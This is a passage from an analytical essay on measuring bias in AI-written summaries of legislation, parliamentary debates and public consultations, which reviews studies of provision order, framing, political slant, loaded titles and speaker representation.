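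The rent bill's six provisions have 720 possible orders, but six orders are enough to put every provision in every position once. The tester moves the first provision to the end, summarises the bill, and repeats until the original order returns. This keeps most neighbouring provisions together, which is useful when a provision refers to "the preceding section", but it means the test can't separate the effect of a provision's position from the effect of its neighbours. Random orders can separate the two effects but require more runs.

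Shuffling a bill's provisions also helps to identify the source of a coverage gap. If the gap disappears, it came from the drafting order, and if it remains, it came from the summariser's choice of content. Suppose a summariser always reports the first two provisions. On the rent bill as drafted, it reports the cap and the exemption, and the gap is zero. If the drafters had put the right to withhold rent second, it would have produced A's selection, and if they had put the fines second, it would have produced B's. Over a full set of shuffled orders, each provision appears in a third of its summaries, so its average coverage is 33 points for both panels. A summariser that always chose the cap and the right to withhold rent would score 65 and 40 in every order.

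The shuffling test has limits. Sections of a bill refer to one another, so each must keep its original number when it moves. A model may then treat a bill whose sections run 4, 1, 6 as damaged. Definitions cause less trouble if they stay at the front in every version. In a debate, speeches answer earlier speeches, so the effect of speaking order needs a different test. Shuffling also concerns only the order of the source, not the order in which the summary presents the selected material.

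Position effects can also come from ordinary software. The prompt for commercial models in the study by Carvão and colleagues had room for up to 35,000 characters of each policy, according to the study's appendix, *Policy Attributes and Rubrics*. A law such as the EU's AI Act is many times longer. If a tool cuts a bill off at a limit like that, an expiry date on the last page never reaches the model and so can't appear in the summary. Testers should check for truncation before looking for subtler causes.

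### Different models, different policy aims

Two agencies that give the same bill to different models might get summaries with different content. A study by Carvão and colleagues is relevant, though it asked models for scores, not summaries. They collected 91 AI policies, including laws, executive orders and a few European documents. They gave six commercial models a checklist of 31 items grouped under five aims: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Each model scored each item from 0 (not addressed) to 100 (a central focus with enforceable rules).

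The table gives the results, rounded to whole numbers, for the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. The last row is a reference score that Carvão and colleagues computed without asking a chatbot. Their software turned each 200-word piece of a policy and each checklist item into vectors, and kept the closest match for each item.

| Model | Antitrust | Industrial policy | National security | Civil and human rights | Safety and security |
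|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79 | 1 | 4 | 29 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 4 | 4 | 33 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 3 | 11 | 54 | 25 |
| Grok 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 3 | 0 | 45 | 11 |
| Reference | 50 | 39 | 43 | 46 | 44 |

All six models rated the law as mainly about competition, but their other scores differed. GPT-5.2 gave safety and security 28 points and DeepSeek gave it none, while Grok's score for civil rights was twice GPT-5.2's. Scores also differed for the AI provisions of the 2026 US defence authorisation act, where Grok gave safety and security 19 points and Gemini gave it 55.

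Carvão and colleagues conclude that commercial models reduce a policy to its headline theme, while their reference captures its secondary aims. The first claim is partly right, but Gemini and Grok both gave the Digital Markets Act more than 50 points for civil and human rights, although Carvão and colleagues say their scores reflected only its headline category. The second claim is doubtful. The reference gives the Colorado AI Act, which is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, 54 points for antitrust. That is more than the 50 it gives the Digital Markets Act, which exists to promote competition. All six commercial models gave the Colorado law zero for antitrust, which looks more accurate.

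Carvão and colleagues concede that their method may compress scores into a narrow range and that it measures whether a topic is present, not what the law does about it. A clause exempting small firms from audits would still score well on audits. So the reference can't show that a commercial model missed something. The differences among the six commercial models are better evidence, because all six had the same prompt.

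*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), an article by the same team in Tech Policy Press, gives a more concrete example, a since-revoked Biden administration rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. When asked what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all answered national security. When given the detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified cybersecurity safeguards, compliance duties and audits, while Grok still treated the rule mainly as an export control. The article reports that Grok reduced policies to one dominant aim in nearly two-thirds of cases, and that over a third of the time, that aim took more than 80% of its total score.

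Those figures call for some caution. The article groups Kimi with Grok and DeepSeek as models that tend to ignore secondary aims, but the paper groups it with GPT-5.2 and Claude as models that spread their scores more widely. The article also says the pattern held across another 883 AI governance documents, but for those the paper compares only GPT-5.2, Kimi and the reference, and only on which aim each ranked first. The three gave broadly similar results for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, and differed mainly over whether to file a document under safety or national security. These results are better evidence of agreement on the main theme than of different blind spots.

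These scores could also understate or overstate how much a model would omit from a summary. The checklist named every item, so a model had to consider audits even if it would otherwise have missed them. A model writing a summary gets no such prompt and may leave out more. But a low score doesn't prove that a model missed a provision. Grok may have identified the audit rules but rated them too minor to score, and it might still have mentioned them in a summary.

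Researchers could test this directly with little effort. They could ask the same six models, or their successors, for a 100-word summary of each of the 91 policies, then count how many of the policy's provisions under each aim appear in the summary. They should run each model several times, because ordinary variation between one model's summaries could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between vendors.

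## Order, emphasis and wording

After choosing which provisions to include in a summary, a writer still has to decide what order to put them in, how much space to give each one and how to word it. Researchers call these choices framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the best-known definition in *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (1993). He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the right or what to do about it. A writer can make something salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol.

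The coverage gap already measures the selection part of Entman's definition. Order, space and wording need separate measures, because two summaries can mention the same provisions and still favor different sides.

### The framing of Summaries A and B

Equivalency framing states the same fact in different words. In the classic example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the same health programme is described as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 of them die. A subtler example is the choice between "The bill exempts buildings less than 15 years old" and "The bill applies only to buildings at least 15 years old" in a summary of the rent bill. The two sentences are logically equivalent, but the first draws attention to the landlords who are exempt and the second to those who are covered.

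Emphasis framing stresses different facts, all of them true. Most of the contrast between A and B is of this kind.

| Difference | Summary A | Summary B | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words for the rent cap | "limiting rent rises" | "price controls" | Nearly equivalency |
| Second provision mentioned | Right to withhold rent | Fines | Emphasis |
| People mentioned | Tenants | Landlords | Emphasis |
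| Main verb | "protects" | "imposes" | Loaded wording |

The two phrases for the cap are not equivalent. The other phrase implies "price control", but a price control could also be a freeze or a fixed maximum rent. A program could detect this by checking entailment in both directions. The verbs don't fit neatly into either type. "Protects" is a forecast, and "imposes" is true of any legal duty, though people seldom use it for duties they approve of.

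A writer correcting a summary can usually fix the wording without adding much length, for example by stating the 5% limit in place of either phrase. Emphasis is harder to fix because, in a short summary, giving one provision more space means giving another less.

### What order does on its own

A and B both open with the cap, so order plays no part in the difference between them. Its effect is easier to see if A's two halves change places:

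> Summary A, reversed: The bill lets tenants withhold rent over unrepaired defects and protects them by limiting rent rises.

Both versions contain the same provisions and have the same precision, recall and 25-point coverage gap. But summary A makes the bill seem to be about rents, while the reversed version makes it seem to be mainly about tenants who stop paying, and only secondarily about a rent cap.

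Dividing each provision's points by its place in the summary is a simple way to make the coverage gap sensitive to order. The first provision counts in full, the second counts half and the third counts a third. The results below use the tenant and landlord panels' weights from the previous section and are rounded to whole points. All four gaps favour tenants.

| Summary | Tenants | Landlords | Gap |
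|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| A, reversed | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Full list, in the bill's order | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Full list, right to withhold rent first and fines last | 56 | 37 | 19 |

The last row lists the provisions in the order that most favours tenants under these weights. It omits nothing, so an ordinary coverage score would be perfect for both panels, but its gap is larger than A's. Putting the fines first and the right to withhold rent last would produce an equally large gap in the landlords' favour.

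The divisor is arbitrary, since attention may fall faster or slower than it implies, and some readers remember the end of a list best. The measure also shows only whose concerns come first. A summary can put tenants' information first and still reduce support for the bill. An opponent of the bill might choose the reversed version of A, because letting tenants withhold rent sounds more drastic than limiting rent rises.

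A summary that follows the order of the bill lets the drafters decide what comes first. Ranking provisions by legal effect is better where it gives a clear order. For a contested pair, such as the right to withhold rent and the fines, a tool could put one first in half the copies and the other first in the rest. Each reader would still see only one order, but neither side's provision would always come first. Several American states rotate candidates' names between ballots for the same reason.

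### Measuring changes in tone

Tone is the easiest part of framing to score in bulk. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from CNN and NPR. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. They counted a summary as changing the framing if its label differed from its source's.

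On average, 21.86% of summaries changed the tone of the source text. The rate ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for the small model Phi-3, both for summaries of reviews. Hardly any summaries reversed the tone completely. In summaries of interviews, the most common changes were from negative to neutral (9% to 13% of summaries, depending on the model) and from neutral to negative (7% to 9%).

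One of their examples shows how debatable these labels can be. A customer praises a tablet's price, apps and speed, complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and ends by returning it. The judge labeled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. The summary omitted some of the praise, but it also reported the return, which is arguably the customer's verdict.

The judge's own errors could explain much of the result. On a sample of 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of sources and 8% of summaries at random, about 15% of pairs would receive different labels even when the summary changed nothing (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.15). Three of the four models scored between 14.5% and 16% on reviews. The judge probably makes some of the same mistakes on a review and its summary, which would reduce the number of false alarms. Phi-3's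 34.5% is too high for these errors alone to explain. Alessa and colleagues report no accuracy check for the interviews.

This test would be of some use on the rent bill. The bill's text is neutral in tone, and a judge would probably label A positive and B negative, so the test would count both as changed. But it would miss a slanted choice of provisions, and reversing A would leave its tone about the same.

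Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries favour the opening of the source. They split each text into thirds, converted the thirds and the summary into vectors, and counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. On average, 5.94% of summaries counted as biased. Some of these cases may be harmless, since a review often names the product at the start and a summary has to name it too. Favouring the opening would do more harm in summaries of bills, which often open with the sponsors' case, and of debates, where Cunningham and colleagues found that models can leave speakers out because of when they spoke.

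Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. Alessa and colleagues tested a prompt that described the model as "an unbiased summarizer" and told it not to skip any part of the text or alter its sentiment. They tried it on three models with both kinds of text, and in all six cases the share of summaries favouring the opening rose, from between 4% and 7% to between 14% and 23%. The effect on tone was mixed. The share of reviews whose framing changed fell from 34.5% to 25.5% with Phi-3 but rose from 14.9% to 24.0% with Llama 3.2.

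Another remedy made negative words less probable as the model wrote. It cut Llama 3 8B's rate of framing changes on reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%. On legislation it could create a slant, because summaries that avoid words like "fines" and "prohibits" would favor the sponsors of almost any bill. All of these models are now old and most were small, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The study is easy to repeat, preferably with a judge whose accuracy on bills people have checked.

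### Political slant in news summaries

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) made an early attempt to measure political slant directly in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*. They had four models, all long since superseded, summarize 20,344 American news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. The models wrote three summaries of each article: an ordinary one, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the ordinary summaries from the Democratic ones and another to tell them from the Republican ones. If the first classifier is less accurate, the ordinary summaries are presumably more like the Democratic ones. The paper's index of slant is the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's, so a negative figure indicates a Democratic lean.

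The average was −2.83 percentage points. The extremes both concerned guns, at −9.49 for Google's PaLM 2 and +1.33 for a model called Vicuna.

These figures are weak evidence of slant. When trained and tested on summaries from the same model, the classifiers were right only 55% and 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The index also doesn't control for slant in the articles. If the news search returned more left-leaning articles, even a faithful summary would resemble the Democratic version. And if the models exaggerated more when asked to write as Republicans than as Democrats, the Republican versions would be easier to identify regardless of any slant in the ordinary summary.

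The vocabulary that Vijay and colleagues extracted may be more useful than the index. On immigration, the Democratic summaries used "comprehensive" and "reform" more often, and the Republican ones used "security" and "fence". A checker could search ordinary summaries for such words, but it would need to look at the source first. A summary of a bill to build a border fence has to mention a fence.

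*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,000 news articles, balanced between left, centre and right according to the media-rating company AllSides. The models summarised each article in about 100 tokens, with four prompts asking for a faithful, a centrist, a left-leaning and a right-leaning summary. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary left, centre or right. The table gives the percentage that received the intended label, which for a faithful summary is the label of the original article.

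| Model | Faithful | Centrist | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 97.4 | 84.5 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9 | 95.2 | 51.9 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 95.2 | 64.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 83.4 |

Mislabelled summaries were usually labelled "centre". Summaries written to a left or right prompt were rarely labelled as the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this pattern centre-collapse and suggest that safety training makes models more likely to use cautious wording. In their conclusion, they treat that explanation as more or less established, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

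The judge is again a problem, because Gemini often disagrees with AllSides even about complete articles. When Gemini labelled 12,000 of them, its agreement with AllSides was 0.205 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With three equally common labels, that means matching about 47% of them. For the faithful summaries in the table, the match was 41% to 44%. The two sets of articles differ, but the comparison suggests that most of the mismatch did not come from summarising. Gemini labelled as centre many articles that AllSides places on the left or right, so it would probably have given a perfectly faithful summary of one of them the same wrong label.

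The results for slanted prompts are harder to dismiss, because Gemini recognised 95% of Grok's left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones, which shows that it can identify an obvious slant. DeepSeek's much lower figures therefore probably mean that its summaries were less slanted. For all five models, Gemini recognised the requested slant more often with the left prompt than with the right one, but with a single judge we can't tell whether the models write left-leaning text more readily or Gemini recognises it more readily. Summaries slanted on request are also weak evidence of how a model writes when nobody asks for a slant.

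### Is the centre neutral?

If some models do pull their sources towards the centre, many officials would welcome it. Readers on both sides tend to distrust heated language, and a civil servant summarising the rent bill would rather sound bland than partisan.

Moderate wording can misrepresent a source that is not centrist. A landlords' association might write in its consultation response that the rent cap "will ruin small landlords". A summary that reports "concerns about the effect on small landlords" has changed what the association said. A minister who reads it could reasonably conclude that the landlords have reservations but would accept the bill. If a tenants' group called the cap "worthless" and the summary reported that the group "would welcome further measures", the summary would mislead the minister in the other direction.

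The tendency to describe bills in moderate terms favours whoever proposes the more drastic law. For example, a summary might say that a bill "reforms the structure of the courts" when the bill abolishes a court. If one party's bills in a given year make small changes and the other's make large ones, moderate wording considerably favours the second party, whichever party that is.

An average over many documents can hide this completely. Suppose a judge places each source and each summary on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and a researcher fits a straight line to the results:

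> Summary's position = *a* + *b* × source's position

Here *a* is the lean, which is the position of the summary when the source is centrist, and *b* is the share of the source's own position that survives. A summariser that turns −1 into −0.4 and +1 into +0.4 has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.4. An audit that measured only the lean would pass it, even though it removes 60% of every source's position. A summariser that turns −1 into −0.6 and +1 into +0.2 has the same *b* but leans left by 0.2.

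The same judge should score both the source and the summary. If it pulls all scores towards the centre in the same proportion, the effect on *b* cancels out. Random errors in the source scores still push the estimate of *b* towards zero, so a judge as unreliable as Gemini was on full articles could make a faithful summariser appear to moderate everything.

A single scale also combines the summariser's own wording, which should be moderate, with the positions the summary reports, which should keep their full strength. For example, "The association said the cap would ruin small landlords" conveys how strongly the association objects without taking a side on whether it is right. A judge could score the reported position and the wording separately, first asking what position the summary attributes to the source and then whether the surrounding words favour anyone.

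### When the source is already loaded

Loaded language is harder to summarize neutrally in a law than in a consultation response. Readers expect a consultation response to be partisan, and a summary can easily attribute the wording to the respondent. When a law's title or stated aims are loaded, they also carry official authority.

Both American parties give laws and orders titles that promote them. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which mainly funded clean energy through tax credits, let Medicare negotiate some drug prices and raised taxes on large companies. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to change 2023 inflation by no more than 0.1 percentage points in either direction. President Biden's 2023 order on AI is titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). President Trump signed *Removing Barriers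 to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* in January 2025 and *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* that July. The January order says that American dominance in AI will serve "human flourishing" and instructs officials to write an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025).

A summariser can repeat the document's terms, replace them or attribute them. The table shows each policy applied to two of these titles and to a version of the rent bill whose sponsors define any rise above 5% as "rent gouging".

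| Source | Repeat | Replace | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation Reduction Act | The act reduces inflation through clean energy and lower drug prices. | The act subsidises clean energy and lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices. | The act, which its sponsors said would reduce inflation, subsidises clean energy and lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices. |
| *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* | The order keeps woke AI out of government. | The order sets political neutrality rules for language models that agencies buy. | The order sets neutrality rules for language models that agencies buy, to prevent what it calls "woke AI". |
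| Rent bill | The bill bans rent gouging. | Landlords may raise rents by no more than 5% a year. | The bill bans what it calls "rent gouging", meaning any rise above 5% a year. |

**Repeating** a document's terms is the easiest option for the summariser. It requires no political judgement, treats both parties alike, and lets anyone check the result against the source. Readers also need a law's real name to find it or to follow a debate about it. But sponsors then benefit from choosing the most flattering words, because every summary spreads them. Repetition also tends to turn a name into a claim. "The Inflation Reduction Act subsidises clean energy" only uses the name, but "the act reduces inflation" asserts an effect that the budget office did not expect.

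Existing summaries also present an order's aims as its effects. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, has a machine-generated summary of President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which states that the order "enhances AI capacity to protect against illegal computer access", as if this had already happened. The database labels the text as awaiting review and advises caution. AGORA's summary of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is a little more careful. It says the order prescribes measures "to improve" American innovation while preserving privacy, which at least presents improvement as a purpose. It does not say whose purpose it is, or whether the measures were likely to achieve it.

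**Replacing** the terms tells readers what the law does, which is what they most need to know, but the new words may be loaded too. In a list of the orders that Trump signed in July 2025, Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* describes one as "maintaining unbiased AI systems", apparently meaning the order on "woke AI". The phrase is more polite than the order's title but arguably more favourable to the order, since it implies that the systems are unbiased and that the order will keep them so. The White House also dropped "woke" in a June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which refers to AI models that include "ideological biases or social agendas". A model that moderated the title might choose the same words. They sound more neutral than "woke", but they still presuppose that the models the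 order targets have such biases.

Replacing a loaded word can also hide useful information. Readers can infer a good deal about which biases the sponsors had in mind from their use of "woke" in a title, even though the rules themselves refer to neutrality in general.

Attributing the terms keeps that information and makes clear whose words they are. It takes more space, as the table shows, and a summary that attributes every phrase is tiring to read. Quotation marks can also suggest disbelief. A summariser that wrote "the so-called Inflation Reduction Act" but used Republican titles without comment would be slanted, even if each choice looked defensible alone.

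The best policy is probably to give the official title once, identified as a title, and then describe the law's rules in ordinary words. The summary can also attribute a purpose to the sponsors when that helps readers understand the law. When a disputed term has a legal definition, as "rent gouging" does in the table and "human cloning" did in Missouri, the summary should include the definition, because courts will apply it.

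Testers could check how much a title influences a model by keeping the rent bill's six provisions the same and giving it three titles, such as the Fair Rents and Tenant Protection Act, the Rental Housing Price Control Act and the Residential Rents Act. If "protects" appeared in 14 of 20 summaries under the first title and 2 of 20 under the third, the title would be influencing how the model framed the bill.

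### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

A summariser can usually choose plainer words than its source, but an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use a loaded term even when their source has a plain one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the order replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the change covers agencies' reports, websites, public communications and other non-statutory documents. It would presumably apply to an agency's summary of a bill on artificial intelligence.

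The law firm also notes that the legal definition remains the same. "Super Intelligence" covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry usually uses the word for an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. If a summary says that a bill regulates "Super Intelligence" in hiring, a reader could easily think the bill is about machines smarter than any person, when it is about software that sorts job applications. The term would be officially correct, but the summary would fail the test of whether its readers come away with a false belief.

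The administration defends the new name by arguing that current systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence, so the old term understates their abilities. This argument has some force for the most capable models, but the order applies the name to the simplest ones too.

Using the term "artificial intelligence" has become a political signal. Giella reports that Trump has called people who still use it the enemy. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, has ordered state agencies to keep using it. Representative Ted Lieu, also a California Democrat, says Congress will not adopt the new term except for models that approach or reach real superintelligence. A federal agency and a California agency could therefore summarise the same bill in different words, each following its own government's rules. Wording can vary even within a federal agency,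 as on the State Department's page about its Pax Silica initiative, which mentions "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

A summariser outside the executive branch can repeat the source's term, but readers of a bill that says "artificial intelligence" and a federal report that says "Super Intelligence" may not realise that both concern the same systems. Replacing "Super Intelligence" with "AI" would be clearer to most people, but someone searching for the official term would miss the summary. Attribution, as in "AI, which federal agencies now call 'Super Intelligence'", solves both problems in a few words.

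Federal agencies may not be free to write that. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term in any applicable setting. An agency could still give the definition of "Super Intelligence" after the term, so readers learn which systems a bill covers. It could also avoid both terms and write that the hiring bill regulates software that ranks or rejects job applicants.

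## Fair representation of speakers and respondents

A summary of a debate or public consultation can report everyone it mentions accurately and still leave out one side's speakers more often than the other's. An evaluation therefore needs to compare how the summary represents different people, as well as check what it says about the proposal.

### Inclusion bias and hallucination bias

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) defines inclusion bias as a case where belonging to a group changes a person's chance of appearing in the summary, even though the source gives people from each group similar prominence. Suppose that 20 tenants and 10 landlords speak at a hearing on the rent bill, and a summary mentions 10 of the tenants and 5 of the landlords. Tenants get twice as many mentions, but half of each group appears, so the summary would have no inclusion bias under this definition.

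A tester can measure bias by comparing each group's odds of being mentioned in a summary. If a summary mentions 12 of 20 tenants and 4 of 10 landlords, the odds are 12 to 8, or 1.5, for tenants and 4 to 6, or about 0.67, for landlords. Dividing the tenants' odds by the landlords' gives 2.25. Subtracting 1, so that zero means no bias, gives a score of 1.25. A single summary could reach that score by chance, so the tester needs to score many summaries.

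Other researchers want each group to get equal space whatever the source contains. Steen and Markert reject that standard for summaries because it would require the summariser to correct the source instead of reporting it.

Hallucination bias is bias in what a summary makes up. Steen and Markert look at whether the people a model invents tend to belong to one group. In a summary of a debate, a model is more likely to misstate a speaker's position than to invent a speaker, so hallucination bias there means inventing or distorting what some groups said more often than what others said.

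Both are hard to measure in real documents, because groups differ in what they talk about. In two collections of news stories, Steen and Markert found that stories with more words for men contained more sport, and stories with more words for women contained more about family. They built some crude summarisers to test the measure. One was deliberately sexist and picked sentences about men from sports stories and about women from family stories. Another ignored gender but took more sentences from sports stories. On one collection, the sexist summariser scored 0.10 and the other 0.14, so the sexist one looked fairer, even after an adjustment for how often the stories mentioned each gender.

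To address this, they swapped the names, pronouns and titles in 683 real articles to produce 13,660 versions that differed only in who was male and who was female. Seven models, all now old, had inclusion scores between 0.00 and 0.04. The gender bias they did find was mostly in invented details, such as a claim that a woman was her company's "first female executive".

A tester can't swap a speaker's political party so easily, because the speech usually reveals it. To study parties, researchers have to use real debates and accept that the speeches differ in other ways too.

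### Fifty debates in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues did this with 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contain 1,242 speeches by 708 members of seven party groups. Five models summarised each debate in four ways, once from the original speeches in many languages and once from the official English translation. That makes 2,000 summaries. The four methods were:

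- **One step.** The model reads the whole debate and summarises it.
- **One step with a request.** The prompt also tells the model to give equal attention to all speakers.
- **Two steps.** The model first summarises each speech under fixed headings, including issue, position, argument and proposal, then combines the results.
- **Three steps.** Before combining them, the model also summarises all the issues together, then all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals.

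The researchers scored each summary speaker by speaker. A separate model, Qwen3, reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and BERTScore compared the reconstruction with the actual speech. A recall gap between groups is a sign of inclusion bias, and a precision gap is a sign of hallucination bias. A speaker whom the summary ignores gets a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, so precision alone would make a model that never mentioned a party look perfectly accurate about it.

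The method depends on Qwen3 finding everything the summary says about a speaker. Three people checked its work for 30 speakers and judged it accurate 96% of the time. Replacing Qwen3 with other models gave similar scores, with correlations of at least 0.74.

Speaking order had the largest effect. The table shows the expected score, from 0 to 1, for a speaker at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' published regression coefficients.

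| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | Three steps: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When summarizing in one step, Claude Sonnet 4 represented opening speakers more than twice as well as those in the middle. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, represented the last speakers best and omitted many of those in the middle. GPT-5 represented speakers much more evenly.

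Asking the models to give speakers equal attention did not significantly change the order effect in any of them. It did make GPT-5's summaries worse, lowering an opening speaker's expected score from 0.50 to 0.32. Perhaps GPT-5 responded to the instruction by giving everyone a line or two, but Cunningham and colleagues don't examine the cause.

Summarising in three steps reduced the order effect in all five models, partly by taking detail away from the opening speakers. Two steps were not enough, and in Phi-4 they made the imbalance much worse, raising the last speaker's expected score from 0.19 to 0.55 while leaving middle speakers at 0.08. A parliament that adopts this method should therefore test the exact sequence of steps it plans to use.

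Some of the order effect may be legitimate. In the European Parliament, the member responsible for a report and the party groups' lead speakers usually talk early, and a human clerk might also give them more space. The regressions do not control for the speaker's role or the length of the speech. Length could also distort the scores, because two sentences can cover most of a one-minute speech but little of a long one. The speakers' importance can't fully explain the effect, because the Claude models favoured the start of the same debates in which Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end.

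Language mattered less than order. Cunningham and colleagues grouped languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text the models had trained on in each. Speakers of languages with fewer articles tended to score lower, and summarising in steps mostly didn't help. But the gap also appeared when the models worked from English translations, so difficulty reading the original language can't fully explain it. The translations may have lost content, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. The scoring may also contribute to the gap, because BERTScore compared English reconstructions with speeches in languages such as Latvian, using software that handles smaller languages less well. Scoring the same summaries against the English translations would help separate these explanations.

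**Party** also made a difference. After adjustment for speaking order, the Claude models represented speeches from left-of-centre groups more fully than those from other groups. The gap was mainly in recall, so the models left out more of what other groups said but did not misreport them more. Phi-4 showed a similar gap only when it summarised in steps. In a single step, it left out so many speakers that no difference between parties was visible. An audit can therefore find no party bias in a poor summariser because the summariser represents nearly everyone poorly.

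The party gap is a good reason to test current models, but it doesn't show that the models studied had a left-wing bias. If left-of-centre members gave shorter speeches or made more concrete proposals, a summariser with no political leaning could produce the same gap. Summaries of the same debates by parliamentary staff would show whether people produce the gap too.

The European Parliament debates are also about twenty years old, because the Parliament later stopped translating its transcripts. They may be in models' training data, and today's parties argue about different things. In *Machine Minds and Political Divides*, Greene, Cross and Greene instead estimate speakers' political positions from AI summaries of European Parliament debates and from the original speeches. Comparing the two estimates could show whether missing content changes where a party seems to stand, which matters more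 to a voter than a slightly lower recall score.

### The audit of Canada's AI consultation

Most consultation respondents never appear by name in the summary, so nobody can reconstruct each person's position from it. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) instead measures how close each person's submission is to the nearest sentence of the summary.

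His test case is the Canadian government's consultation on its AI strategy, held in October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. Mahajan examined two of the eight topics, education and public trust. He compared 2,496 usable submissions on education and 2,757 on trust with the six sentences the official report gives each topic.

His software turns every submission and every summary sentence into a vector. A person's coverage score is the highest similarity between their submission and any of the six sentences:

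> Coverage of person *i* = max over *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the vector for the person's submission, *s*ⱼ is the vector for sentence *j*, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Mahajan counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. He reports that the summaries excluded 16.9% of respondents on education and 15.3% on trust.

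Readers can learn almost nothing about the summaries from those two percentages, because about 16% of values in any normal distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. If the government rewrote its summary so that everyone's score rose by 0.2, the cut-off would rise by 0.2 as well, and the same people would still count as excluded.

Where the low scores fall is more informative. Mahajan's software sorted the submissions into groups by similarity, and GPT-4o-mini named each group after reading ten typical examples. These are the results for trust:

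| Group | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness, and regulatory framework (two groups) | 905 | about 1% |

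The last row is derived from the total of 422 excluded people, about 412 of whom were in the other five groups. On education, the group criticising educational technology had an exclusion rate of 78.6%, while no one in the workforce skills group was excluded.

Mahajan calls the pattern "unambiguous" and concludes that the summaries leave out dissent. Critical groups do have the highest exclusion rates, but other results don't fit that conclusion. At most 10 of the 415 people in the group sceptical of AI's trustworthiness fell below the cut-off, and on education the rate for sceptics was 0.7%. Half of the group on transparency and regulation counted as excluded, although the official passage opens with the point that trust depends on "transparency, accountability and robust governance". The score must therefore reflect something besides whether the summary mentions a person's view.

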